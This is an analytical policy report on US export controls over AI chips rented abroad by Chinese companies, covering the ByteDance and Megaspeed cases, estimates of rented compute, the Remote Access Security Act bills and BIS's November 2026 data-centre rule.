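w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to deploy the chips for AI research. US rules keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200, out of China.

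First, Aivres, a server maker in California, sells Aolani servers containing the chips. Before November 2026, shipping them to Malaysia generally needed no license in practice, as long as neither Aolani nor its parent was Chinese.

Aolani then installs the servers in a data center, and ByteDance sends its data and code there, trains a model and downloads the weights to China. The rental generally needed no license under BIS's cloud opinions, and the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on moving the weights to China.

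US law could therefore intervene mainly when the chips were shipped. *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026) notes that ByteDance was not on the Entity List and had been leasing servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips from Aolani since February 2025. Aolani said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, so the new order was about 25 times as large.

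A cluster of this size could train a very large model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats one B200 as equal to about 2.5 H100s, so 36,000 B200s would equal about 90,000 H100s. If each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days.

Other Chinese companies have made similar deals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan adds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot quotes a data center executive in Singapore who called such arrangements "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

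INF Tech's cluster was much less powerful. On the same assumptions, it would need more than 16 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which supports Tan's view that it could fine-tune a frontier model but not train a new one.

Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan. In the service BIS considered in 2009, by contrast, a customer might briefly use part of a shared pool of machines.

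### Megaspeed's purchases and its customer

The best-documented operator is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road split off its overseas operation. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government. Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, had been an executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

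Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, its purchases would have been illegal without a license, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, which was also to supply Aolani. Aivres is the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. Nvidia could still sell to Aivres because a sale to a company in California is not an export.

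Bloomberg later calculated that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of equipment, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding and November 2025. Thairath Online, summarizing that investigation, says the equipment was worth many thousands of times Megaspeed's cash on hand and that the company did not explain where the money came from.

Internal records suggest that much of it came from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters reviewed (the total in the title is in Singapore dollars, equal to US$13.3 billion). In one entry, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another records an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion. Both work out at about $3.45 million per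 system, so if the systems were similar, the deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware.

This matters because BIS's 2023 rules were also meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that intermediaries acquire for Chinese companies. A customer that pays for the machines in advance and reserves them for years looks a lot like their real buyer. But the entries were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, and a small operator has few other ways to finance such an order. It is unclear how much a Chinese customer could pay in advance before the purchase counted as its own.

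According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, and about $300 million of the contracts were between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The records also don't identify who ultimately used the chips or show any hardware reaching China. The research firm SemiAnalysis had already named Alibaba as Megaspeed's main customer. Nanos, Nishball and Patel add in *MegaSpeed* that they could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud service to test it.

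### The chips that Nvidia did not find

Renting chips to Alibaba in Malaysia was generally legal, but US officials suspect Megaspeed of shipping them on to China without a license, which was illegal.

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia. According to The New York Times, officials were concerned that Nvidia hardware was still in boxes, because a smuggler can show equipment to inspectors and then ship it elsewhere. Nvidia's visits eventually found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left some 50,000 of the imported chips unaccounted for.

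The gap is suspicious, but it does not prove smuggling. Chips could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed could have resold them legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China, allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went there.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

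Four months later, Nvidia told The New York Times that it had found "no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. The "no sell" listing was presumably at least part of the reason.

Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed such an offense, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore also barred her from returning. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

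In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026)). The report is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but Huang's link to the data center does not by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

By then the case had become a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 over his relationship with Alice Huang and returned 11 days later. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed.

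BIS added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List on November 23, citing possible diversion. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US rules. The listing affected Megaspeed's existing business as well as its future purchases. The next day, the data center company DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end an 18-megawatt lease with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne was hoping to sell shares in the United States, so it had a strong reason to avoid a blacklisted tenant.

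### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated it at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100, which is a rough measure because it ignores memory and software.

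ChinaTalk's estimate is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known or reported cluster, such as one Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Each run picked a value from every range, added the values and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is largely a guess, and the three deals with ByteDance, INF Tech and Tencent described above would together account for only about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the median.

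King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead calculated upper and lower bounds on Chinese rentals. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers had sold since 2022. She then subtracted chips sold to China, those used by American AI labs and those owned by companies that don't rent them out, which gave an upper bound of about 9 million. That is the whole commercial rental market, and Chinese companies surely use only a fraction of it. Her lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported Chinese rentals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

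Her lower bound is fairly close to ChinaTalk's median, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on press reports of the same deals. King calculates that even 670,000 would increase the computing power available to Chinese companies by more than 60 percent.

ChinaTalk's other median estimates are about 904,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese-made chips, 460,000 for legal imports and 452,000 for smuggled chips. By these estimates, rental would be the largest single source, at about 36 percent of the total. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end of that range, smuggling could be a larger source than rental.

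Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using a single large cluster of rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts that they can train at that scale because of latency, but the chips exchange data mostly with each other during training, so it hardly matters if the engineers are thousands of miles away. Distance would be more of an obstacle if a developer tried to train one model across many small sites.

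### The guidance of May 13, 2025

On the day the Commerce Department abandoned enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement about training AI models. It warned that access to advanced chips for training could enable weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence work in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS (2025) named three activities that may need a license:

- shipping chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of those places
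- a transfer within a country, meaning a new use or user for chips that a provider already has, to train such models
- support by an American for such training

The second item departed significantly from the cloud opinions because it indicated that a provider might be transferring chips to a customer even though the chips stayed in the same rack.

BIS stated that a license requirement applies to training when there is "knowledge" that the resulting model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, although the list, read alone, seems to cover all training for Chinese companies. Under this guidance, a Malaysian provider would need a license if it knew that its customer was building a model to analyze satellite images for Chinese military intelligence, but not merely because it knew that ByteDance was training a powerful chatbot.

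Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that under these rules, too, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowledge. A provider could therefore have knowledge without reading its customers' code. Contracts, ownership records or a customer's own marketing might be enough, so being unable to see what customers were running became a weaker excuse.

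Separate guidance issued the same day listed red flags, including customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, give vague answers about their parent company, or have no apparent need for so many chips, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. A company that sees a red flag should investigate before going ahead, though the flag does not prove a violation. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS also recommended extra checks on data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and leased 18 megawatts from DayOne alone, so a careful supplier would have had reason to ask questions.

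WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that although the guidance was not a regulation, it gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger license requirements. The guidance did give them knowledge of the general risk, but it is harder to see how a provider could learn from it what a particular customer would do. If the Chinese military later adopted a commercial model, a provider that helped train it would seldom have known this in advance.

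BIS made a stronger threat against foreign providers when it said it might add them to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had not violated the EAR. A provider that depended on Nvidia for its next generation of chips had to take that seriously. Large commercial deals still continued, including ByteDance's with Aolani, and the government did not generally restrict them until its November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies.

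### Loophole or source of leverage

Critics of the old arrangement see little point in stopping a Chinese company from buying a chip if it can train the same model on a rented one. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the pending Remote Access Security Act, called remote access "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The argument is strong for training, which can be done remotely, but weaker for some military uses, such as weapons that must run a model on board.

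Nvidia argues that broad access to American chips keeps foreign developers in the American ecosystem. Tan describes another argument for limiting restrictions, which is that American intelligence agencies might learn about Chinese AI from cloud providers and the government could cut off access in a crisis. He also warns that China could respond to restrictions by limiting rare earth exports, and that data centers in Southeast Asia could buy Chinese chips instead.

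The argument about oversight seems weak for a company like Megaspeed. The surveillance law that Tan cites lets the government collect information from American cloud providers, and he suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries partly to avoid this. The US government had no count of the chips these companies were renting, at least publicly. Tan says BIS could have attached conditions to export licenses, such as limits on remote access, but had not historically done so. For shipments to Malaysia, BIS would first have had to require a license in practice.

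The threat to cut off access is more credible, since a chip in Malaysia is easier to take away from a Chinese developer than one in Shanghai. But a cutoff would not recover models the developer had already trained and taken home, and its effect would depend on what the developer could use instead. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe near-term shortage of AI chips for export. If supplies within China are also tight, losing rented chips would slow some developers considerably, but it would make smuggled chips more valuable.

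## The Remote Access Security Act and other cloud bills

Since 2024, some members of Congress have been trying to give BIS clear authority over rented chips. According to Latham & Watkins, the House passed a first Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a new *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a much narrower bill of the same name, S. 3519, a month earlier. Neither bill was law in early December 2026.

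### What the House bill would let BIS do

ECRA authorizes controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the House bill would add remote access. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. The item can be anything under US jurisdiction under ECRA, which BIS generally takes to mean anything subject to the EAR. That includes unlisted EAR99 items, and American-designed chips in Malaysia if the EAR cover them. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the item's use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

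Most of the bill adds remote access to ECRA's sections on licensing, penalties and enforcement. BIS could then require a license for remote access and bar violators from using American items remotely or giving others remote access to them. BIS would no longer have to show that anything had been exported, so new regulations could override its opinions on cloud computing from 2009 to 2014.

The bill would restrict remote access only after the Secretary made the finding of risk and BIS then wrote regulations specifying which items, users and countries needed a license. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

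Some supporters describe the bill as doing more than it does. Representative Gabe Amo said in the House debate that it "demands that the administration act" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The text contains no such duty, and a Secretary who disliked the policy could leave the power unused. FDD Action, an advocacy group, claims in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), that foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology as a result of the bill, but that would depend on whether and how BIS used the power.

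The required finding would be a weak check on a Secretary who wanted to act. Many ordinary technologies "could" pose a serious risk in some circumstances. A company would also find it hard to challenge the Secretary's judgment in court, because ECRA exempts most actions from the Administrative Procedure Act.

The definition is also limited to access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), takes this to mean at least negligence about the fact that someone is accessing the item remotely. The wording is odd because it describes the foreign user's access and does not mention the provider's state of mind. If a customer in Vietnam has no reason to suspect that a service runs on controlled chips, the definition, read literally, might not cover that customer's access. The provider might then not need a license,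 even if it knew which chips the service used. Congress probably did not intend this. The bill leaves the stricter standard for criminal liability unchanged.

### The narrower Senate bill

The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), differs from the House bill in almost every part of the definition.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
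| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including foreign subsidiaries of those companies |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Finding of risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
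| Duration of the power | No end date | Ten years |

The difference in the type of service probably matters most. The Senate bill takes its definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides cloud services into three kinds. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents basic computing resources and installs its own software, often including the operating system. With platform as a service, the customer supplies a program or data while the provider manages the machines and system software. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as web-based email.

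A Chinese developer that rents servers and sets up its own training software is using infrastructure as a service, so the Senate bill would cover it. If the same developer uploads its data and code to a managed training service, it is probably using platform as a service, which the bill would not cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy research group IAPS, identifies this gap and recommends that the bill also cover platform as a service, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

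This recommendation would close an easy way around the law. But the word "operate" could be a problem, because a person who sends prompts to a hosted model arguably operates it. IAPS seems to mean customers who run their own models on a managed service, and Congress could say so explicitly.

The Senate bill's finding of risk is harder to interpret. If "has demonstrated" requires evidence from actual use, BIS might have to wait before controlling access to a new generation of chips, though it could argue that earlier chips had already demonstrated the risk. The bill's examples of risk include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, finds and exploits software flaws automatically, or evades human oversight through deception. Several frontier models can already find and exploit software flaws, so the examples may limit BIS less than they appear to.

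Neither definition clearly covers engineers who fly to Malaysia and work inside the data center, because they are in the same place as the chips. BIS would have to rely on its existing rules for these engineers.

The House's 2024 version, H.R. 8152, used a narrower definition that covered only items on the Commerce Control List. In the 2026 debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill as limited to "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate bill has those limits, but the text the House passed covers every foreign person.

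### Three customers

Suppose an AI developer in Shanghai rents a thousand Nvidia H100 chips in Malaysia for three months and installs its own training software. Under the assumptions used for ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia, these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, took about the same number by the 6ND formula.

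Both bills would let BIS require a license for this rental once the Secretary had made the necessary finding, because the H100 is on the control list and the developer renting the infrastructure is in China. Neither bill sets a minimum number of chips, so BIS would have to decide whether to regulate someone who rents only one. If the customer were a French company, only the House bill would apply, unless the company's ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of the four countries.

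If a programmer in Toronto calls an American model through its API, the House bill would let BIS treat either the model or the chips running it as the item being accessed. According to IAPS, the House definition appears to cover software as a service, and Baker McKenzie reads it the same way in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would also cover a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio who used a model on a server in Virginia, because the user doesn't have to be abroad.

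The House bill would therefore give Commerce much of the authority it seems to have lacked when it ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. BIS would still have to extend its regulations, such as section 744.22(b), to cover remote access.

The Senate bill would not let BIS regulate the programmer, even if she moved to Beijing, because an API normally provides software as a service rather than infrastructure. The model is also no longer on the control list. BIS could regulate a Beijing company that rented chips to run its own copy of an open-weight model, because that company would be renting infrastructure.

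The third customer is an accountant at a toy company in Shenzhen who uses an online bookkeeping program that runs on a server with controlled chips. The House bill doesn't define "access", but its wording seems broad enough to include her indirect use of those chips. If the Secretary found that the use of advanced chips could pose a serious risk, BIS could require a license for the bookkeeping program. BIS would have no good reason to do so and could easily exempt such services, but the bill wouldn't require an exemption. The Senate bill doesn't cover the accountant because she is using finished software.

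### Arguments over the bills

Supporters mainly argue that export controls should treat renting chips like buying them. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." In February, the *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to prioritize the bill because the gap in export controls lets "foreign bad actors" use advanced chips through the cloud. IAPS also cites King's estimate of Chinese rentals to show what is at stake.

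The consistency argument became more complicated in January 2026, when the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that the reopening and congressional interest in restricting cloud access sent "mixed signals". If a Chinese company can get a license to own an H200 in Beijing, stopping it from renting one in Malaysia makes little sense. But this concerns how BIS should use the power, and with authority over both sales and rentals, it could apply the same policy to each.

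The sponsors also want legal certainty. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) notes that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. McCormick went further and said BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. BIS evidently disagreed by November 2026, when it did not wait for the bill before restricting data centers that serve Chinese companies. A clear statute would still make such rules easier to defend in court.

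Trade lawyers who advise cloud companies stress the bill's burdens. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, expects providers to need closer checks on customers and records of individual transactions. Mondaq's copy of the article adds that cloud companies have built their compliance operations on the nearly 20-year-old understanding that computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advise customers to plan for losing access while BIS considers a license application, which could be a serious problem for a business that normally rents a server in minutes.

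These costs seem acceptable for large chip rentals. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, the Shanghai developer's three months would cost about $4.3 million, and a provider can afford to investigate a customer of that size. Investigating every user of an online bookkeeping program would cost far more relative to what they pay, and would do little for security. BIS could limit the burden with a computing-power threshold and license exceptions for low-risk customers, but under the House bill companies would have to trust it to do so.

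Huizenga welcomed the flexibility the House bill would give "all administrations", but IAPS warns that a very broad bill could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The June order against Anthropic makes this concern more concrete.

IAPS does not rule out covering hosted models in the bill. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to state what BIS can and cannot control, so that the government relies less on powers poorly suited to AI models. This seems better than settling the question with a general phrase about network connections. A separate provision on hosted models could, for example, protect users in allied countries and require a finding that a model has a particular dangerous ability.

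The Senate's narrower approach could also weaken BIS's legal position. If Congress authorized controls only on infrastructure as a service, a company could argue that Congress had deliberately withheld power over hosted models. Companies could make a similar argument against parts of the November rule, which covers more countries than the four in the Senate bill. Congress could prevent these arguments by stating that the new power does not reduce any that BIS already has.

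### The annual defense bill

Freshfields wrote in July that the Remote Access Security Act had a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might otherwise never get a vote.

That month, lawmakers moved to add three measures on exports to China, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The measures appear to have been the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

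On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee considering S. 3519, supported adding a group of chip bills to the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

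It is uncertain whether the Remote Access Security Act is in the package. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying McCormick, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts also have export-control legislation "baked into" the defense bill. McCormick and Cotton sponsor S. 3519, but Banks did not name the bills, and all three senators have worked on other chip legislation.

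If the final package leaves the Act out, the Senate will have until January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, to pass it separately. The House would also have to agree to any changes the Senate makes.

### The 2024 proposal to identify customers

A license requirement for remote access works only if the provider knows who its customer is. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made American cloud infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers' identities, including those of the people who ultimately owned or controlled an account. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same.

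The proposal would also have required providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce could then have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. Unless it did, foreign customers could have continued to rent computing power without a license.

BIS based the proposal on emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, so it did not have to treat a rental as an export. The customer checks came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, the day before he left office, and the AI reporting came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. That removed the direct basis for the AI reporting but left the 2021 order in place. BIS does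 not appear to have issued a final rule.

The rule would have given the government information it still lacks, such as how many chips Chinese companies rent from American providers. It would also have made hiding behind a shell company harder, though a customer with good false documents might still have succeeded. But it would have missed much of the trade in Southeast Asia. Aolani and Megaspeed are not American providers, so the rule would have applied to their customers only if the two companies were reselling an American provider's service. Chinese customers could have moved to such operators to avoid the checks.

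### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report attempts to use American cloud infrastructure against national security.

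American privacy law generally restricts what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers without a court order or similar legal demand, with exceptions such as emergencies. A provider that suspects a customer of being a front for the Chinese military may therefore hesitate to report it. Legal protection for such reports could help BIS find customers who rent from several providers under different names, since each provider sees only part of their activity.

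The bill would leave cloud rentals legal, although Gottheimer and Moolenaar present it as a way to close the cloud loophole. A provider could also choose not to report a profitable customer, and a Malaysian operator would be especially unlikely to volunteer information to the US government. The bill would be more useful alongside a license requirement, because reports from honest providers could reveal customers who had lied to get around that requirement.

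## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

On November 16, 2026, before Congress had passed any of these bills, the Commerce Department released a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires licenses for AI chips in foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and it took effect three days after its release. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule is 132 pages long and Commerce issued it without prior notice and comment. As an "interim final" rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

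BIS uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on the administration's terminology. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of a kind BIS already controlled.

### Licensing the chip instead of the rental

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and renting out computing power is arguably none of these. BIS avoided the problem by attaching the license requirement to the chip instead of treating the rental as an export. Under new section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an AI chip if it knows that a data center will use the chip to supply significant computing power to a company from Macau or a D:5 country, such as China.

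The rule's legal basis seems strong for new shipments, because other end-use controls, such as the one on sales to missile programs, also depend on what the buyer will do with an item.

The basis is less certain for chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and six months later rents 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the new rental as a change in their use. A change of use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export, for example because it bought the chips secondhand.

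The operator could object that its use of the chips has not changed, since it has always rented them out. BIS's 2009 opinion, which treated computing capacity as a service, gives this objection some support. But the opinion concerned the capacity, not the export of the machines that provide it, and BIS can reasonably argue that it may define a restricted use by who benefits.

Rentals that began before the rule are harder for BIS to reach, because nothing about them has changed. BIS gave data centers with these rentals 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". It did not call continued service a violation, perhaps because it doubted that continuing a rental counts as a transfer. The threat could still work, since operators need spare parts and eventually newer chips. But an operator with no plans to expand and a customer committed for seven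 years might decide to ignore it.

The deadline is also tight, because BIS can take 90 days or more to decide on a license application. An operator that spent a month checking its customers before applying might not get an answer in time.

### When the requirement applies

"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, and a company's responsibility depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. In the Japanese example, the chips' original supplier did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect a Chinese customer, and the operator became responsible when it accepted one.

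BIS also expects suppliers and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks go further than the test for a license, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese under that test. A Singapore company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder normally would not, but its supplier should still find out how much influence the shareholder has.

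A Chinese start-up with no Chinese parent might avoid the requirement by really moving its headquarters to Singapore. ByteDance would find it harder to avoid the requirement by using a Singapore company as a go-between. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so an operator that knows ByteDance is the real user needs a license no matter who signs the contract.

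The control covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that manufacturers also sell separately. BIS removed the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content. A server assembled in Taiwan therefore needs a license if it contains covered American chips, even if they make up little of its value.

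BIS will review license applications case by case, so it could approve a rental subject to conditions. It took this approach in January 2026 for sales of some chips to China. For those sales, buyers must screen their own customers for unauthorized remote access, and an outside laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). For a rental, BIS could ask for usage records or limit the number of chips. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a Blackwell chip abroad than of buying one.

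BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not consider them a comparable threat. This lets ByteDance keep using rented chips to recommend TikTok videos. The exemption is reasonable in principle but will be difficult to police, because the same chips can train a language model and many cloud operators cannot see what their customers run. Recent recommender systems also use some of the same designs as language models, so even an operator that could inspect the code might struggle to classify it.

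### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The license requirement applies when Chinese companies get access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" at a data center. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000:

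12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

If one B200 equals 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes, the threshold is about 300 B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped many countries at a total of 790 million TPP each from 2025 through 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That cap is about 66 times the new threshold, but it would have covered a whole country.

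At 40 percent efficiency, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total for that period is

3 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

By the 6ND formula, this is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Training DeepSeek's V3 on the same chips would take about 127 days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old control on model weights, would take more than ten years.

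A company that stays just under the threshold can therefore train a useful model or adapt a larger one, but cannot train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time. However, TPP measures speed, and the threshold does not limit how long a customer may rent. In a year, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times what V3 required. As training methods improve, the same number of chips will also produce better models.

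The largest known rentals are far above the threshold:

| Customer | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Aolani | 36,000 B200s | 1.44 billion | 120 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 600 million | 50 |
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 92 million | 8 |

### Splitting a contract

BIS adds together the computing power at "linked data centers" so that a customer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its rental among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected so that they share resources, distribute work and copy data as a single system. An operator in Japan that supplies a Shanghai developer with 700 H100s in Tokyo and 100 in Osaka would need a license if the two sites were linked, because together they provide 12.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider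 separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

Now suppose the developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator supplies 11.2 million TPP, so none needs a license under section 744.24. Together the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than six times as many as V3 required.

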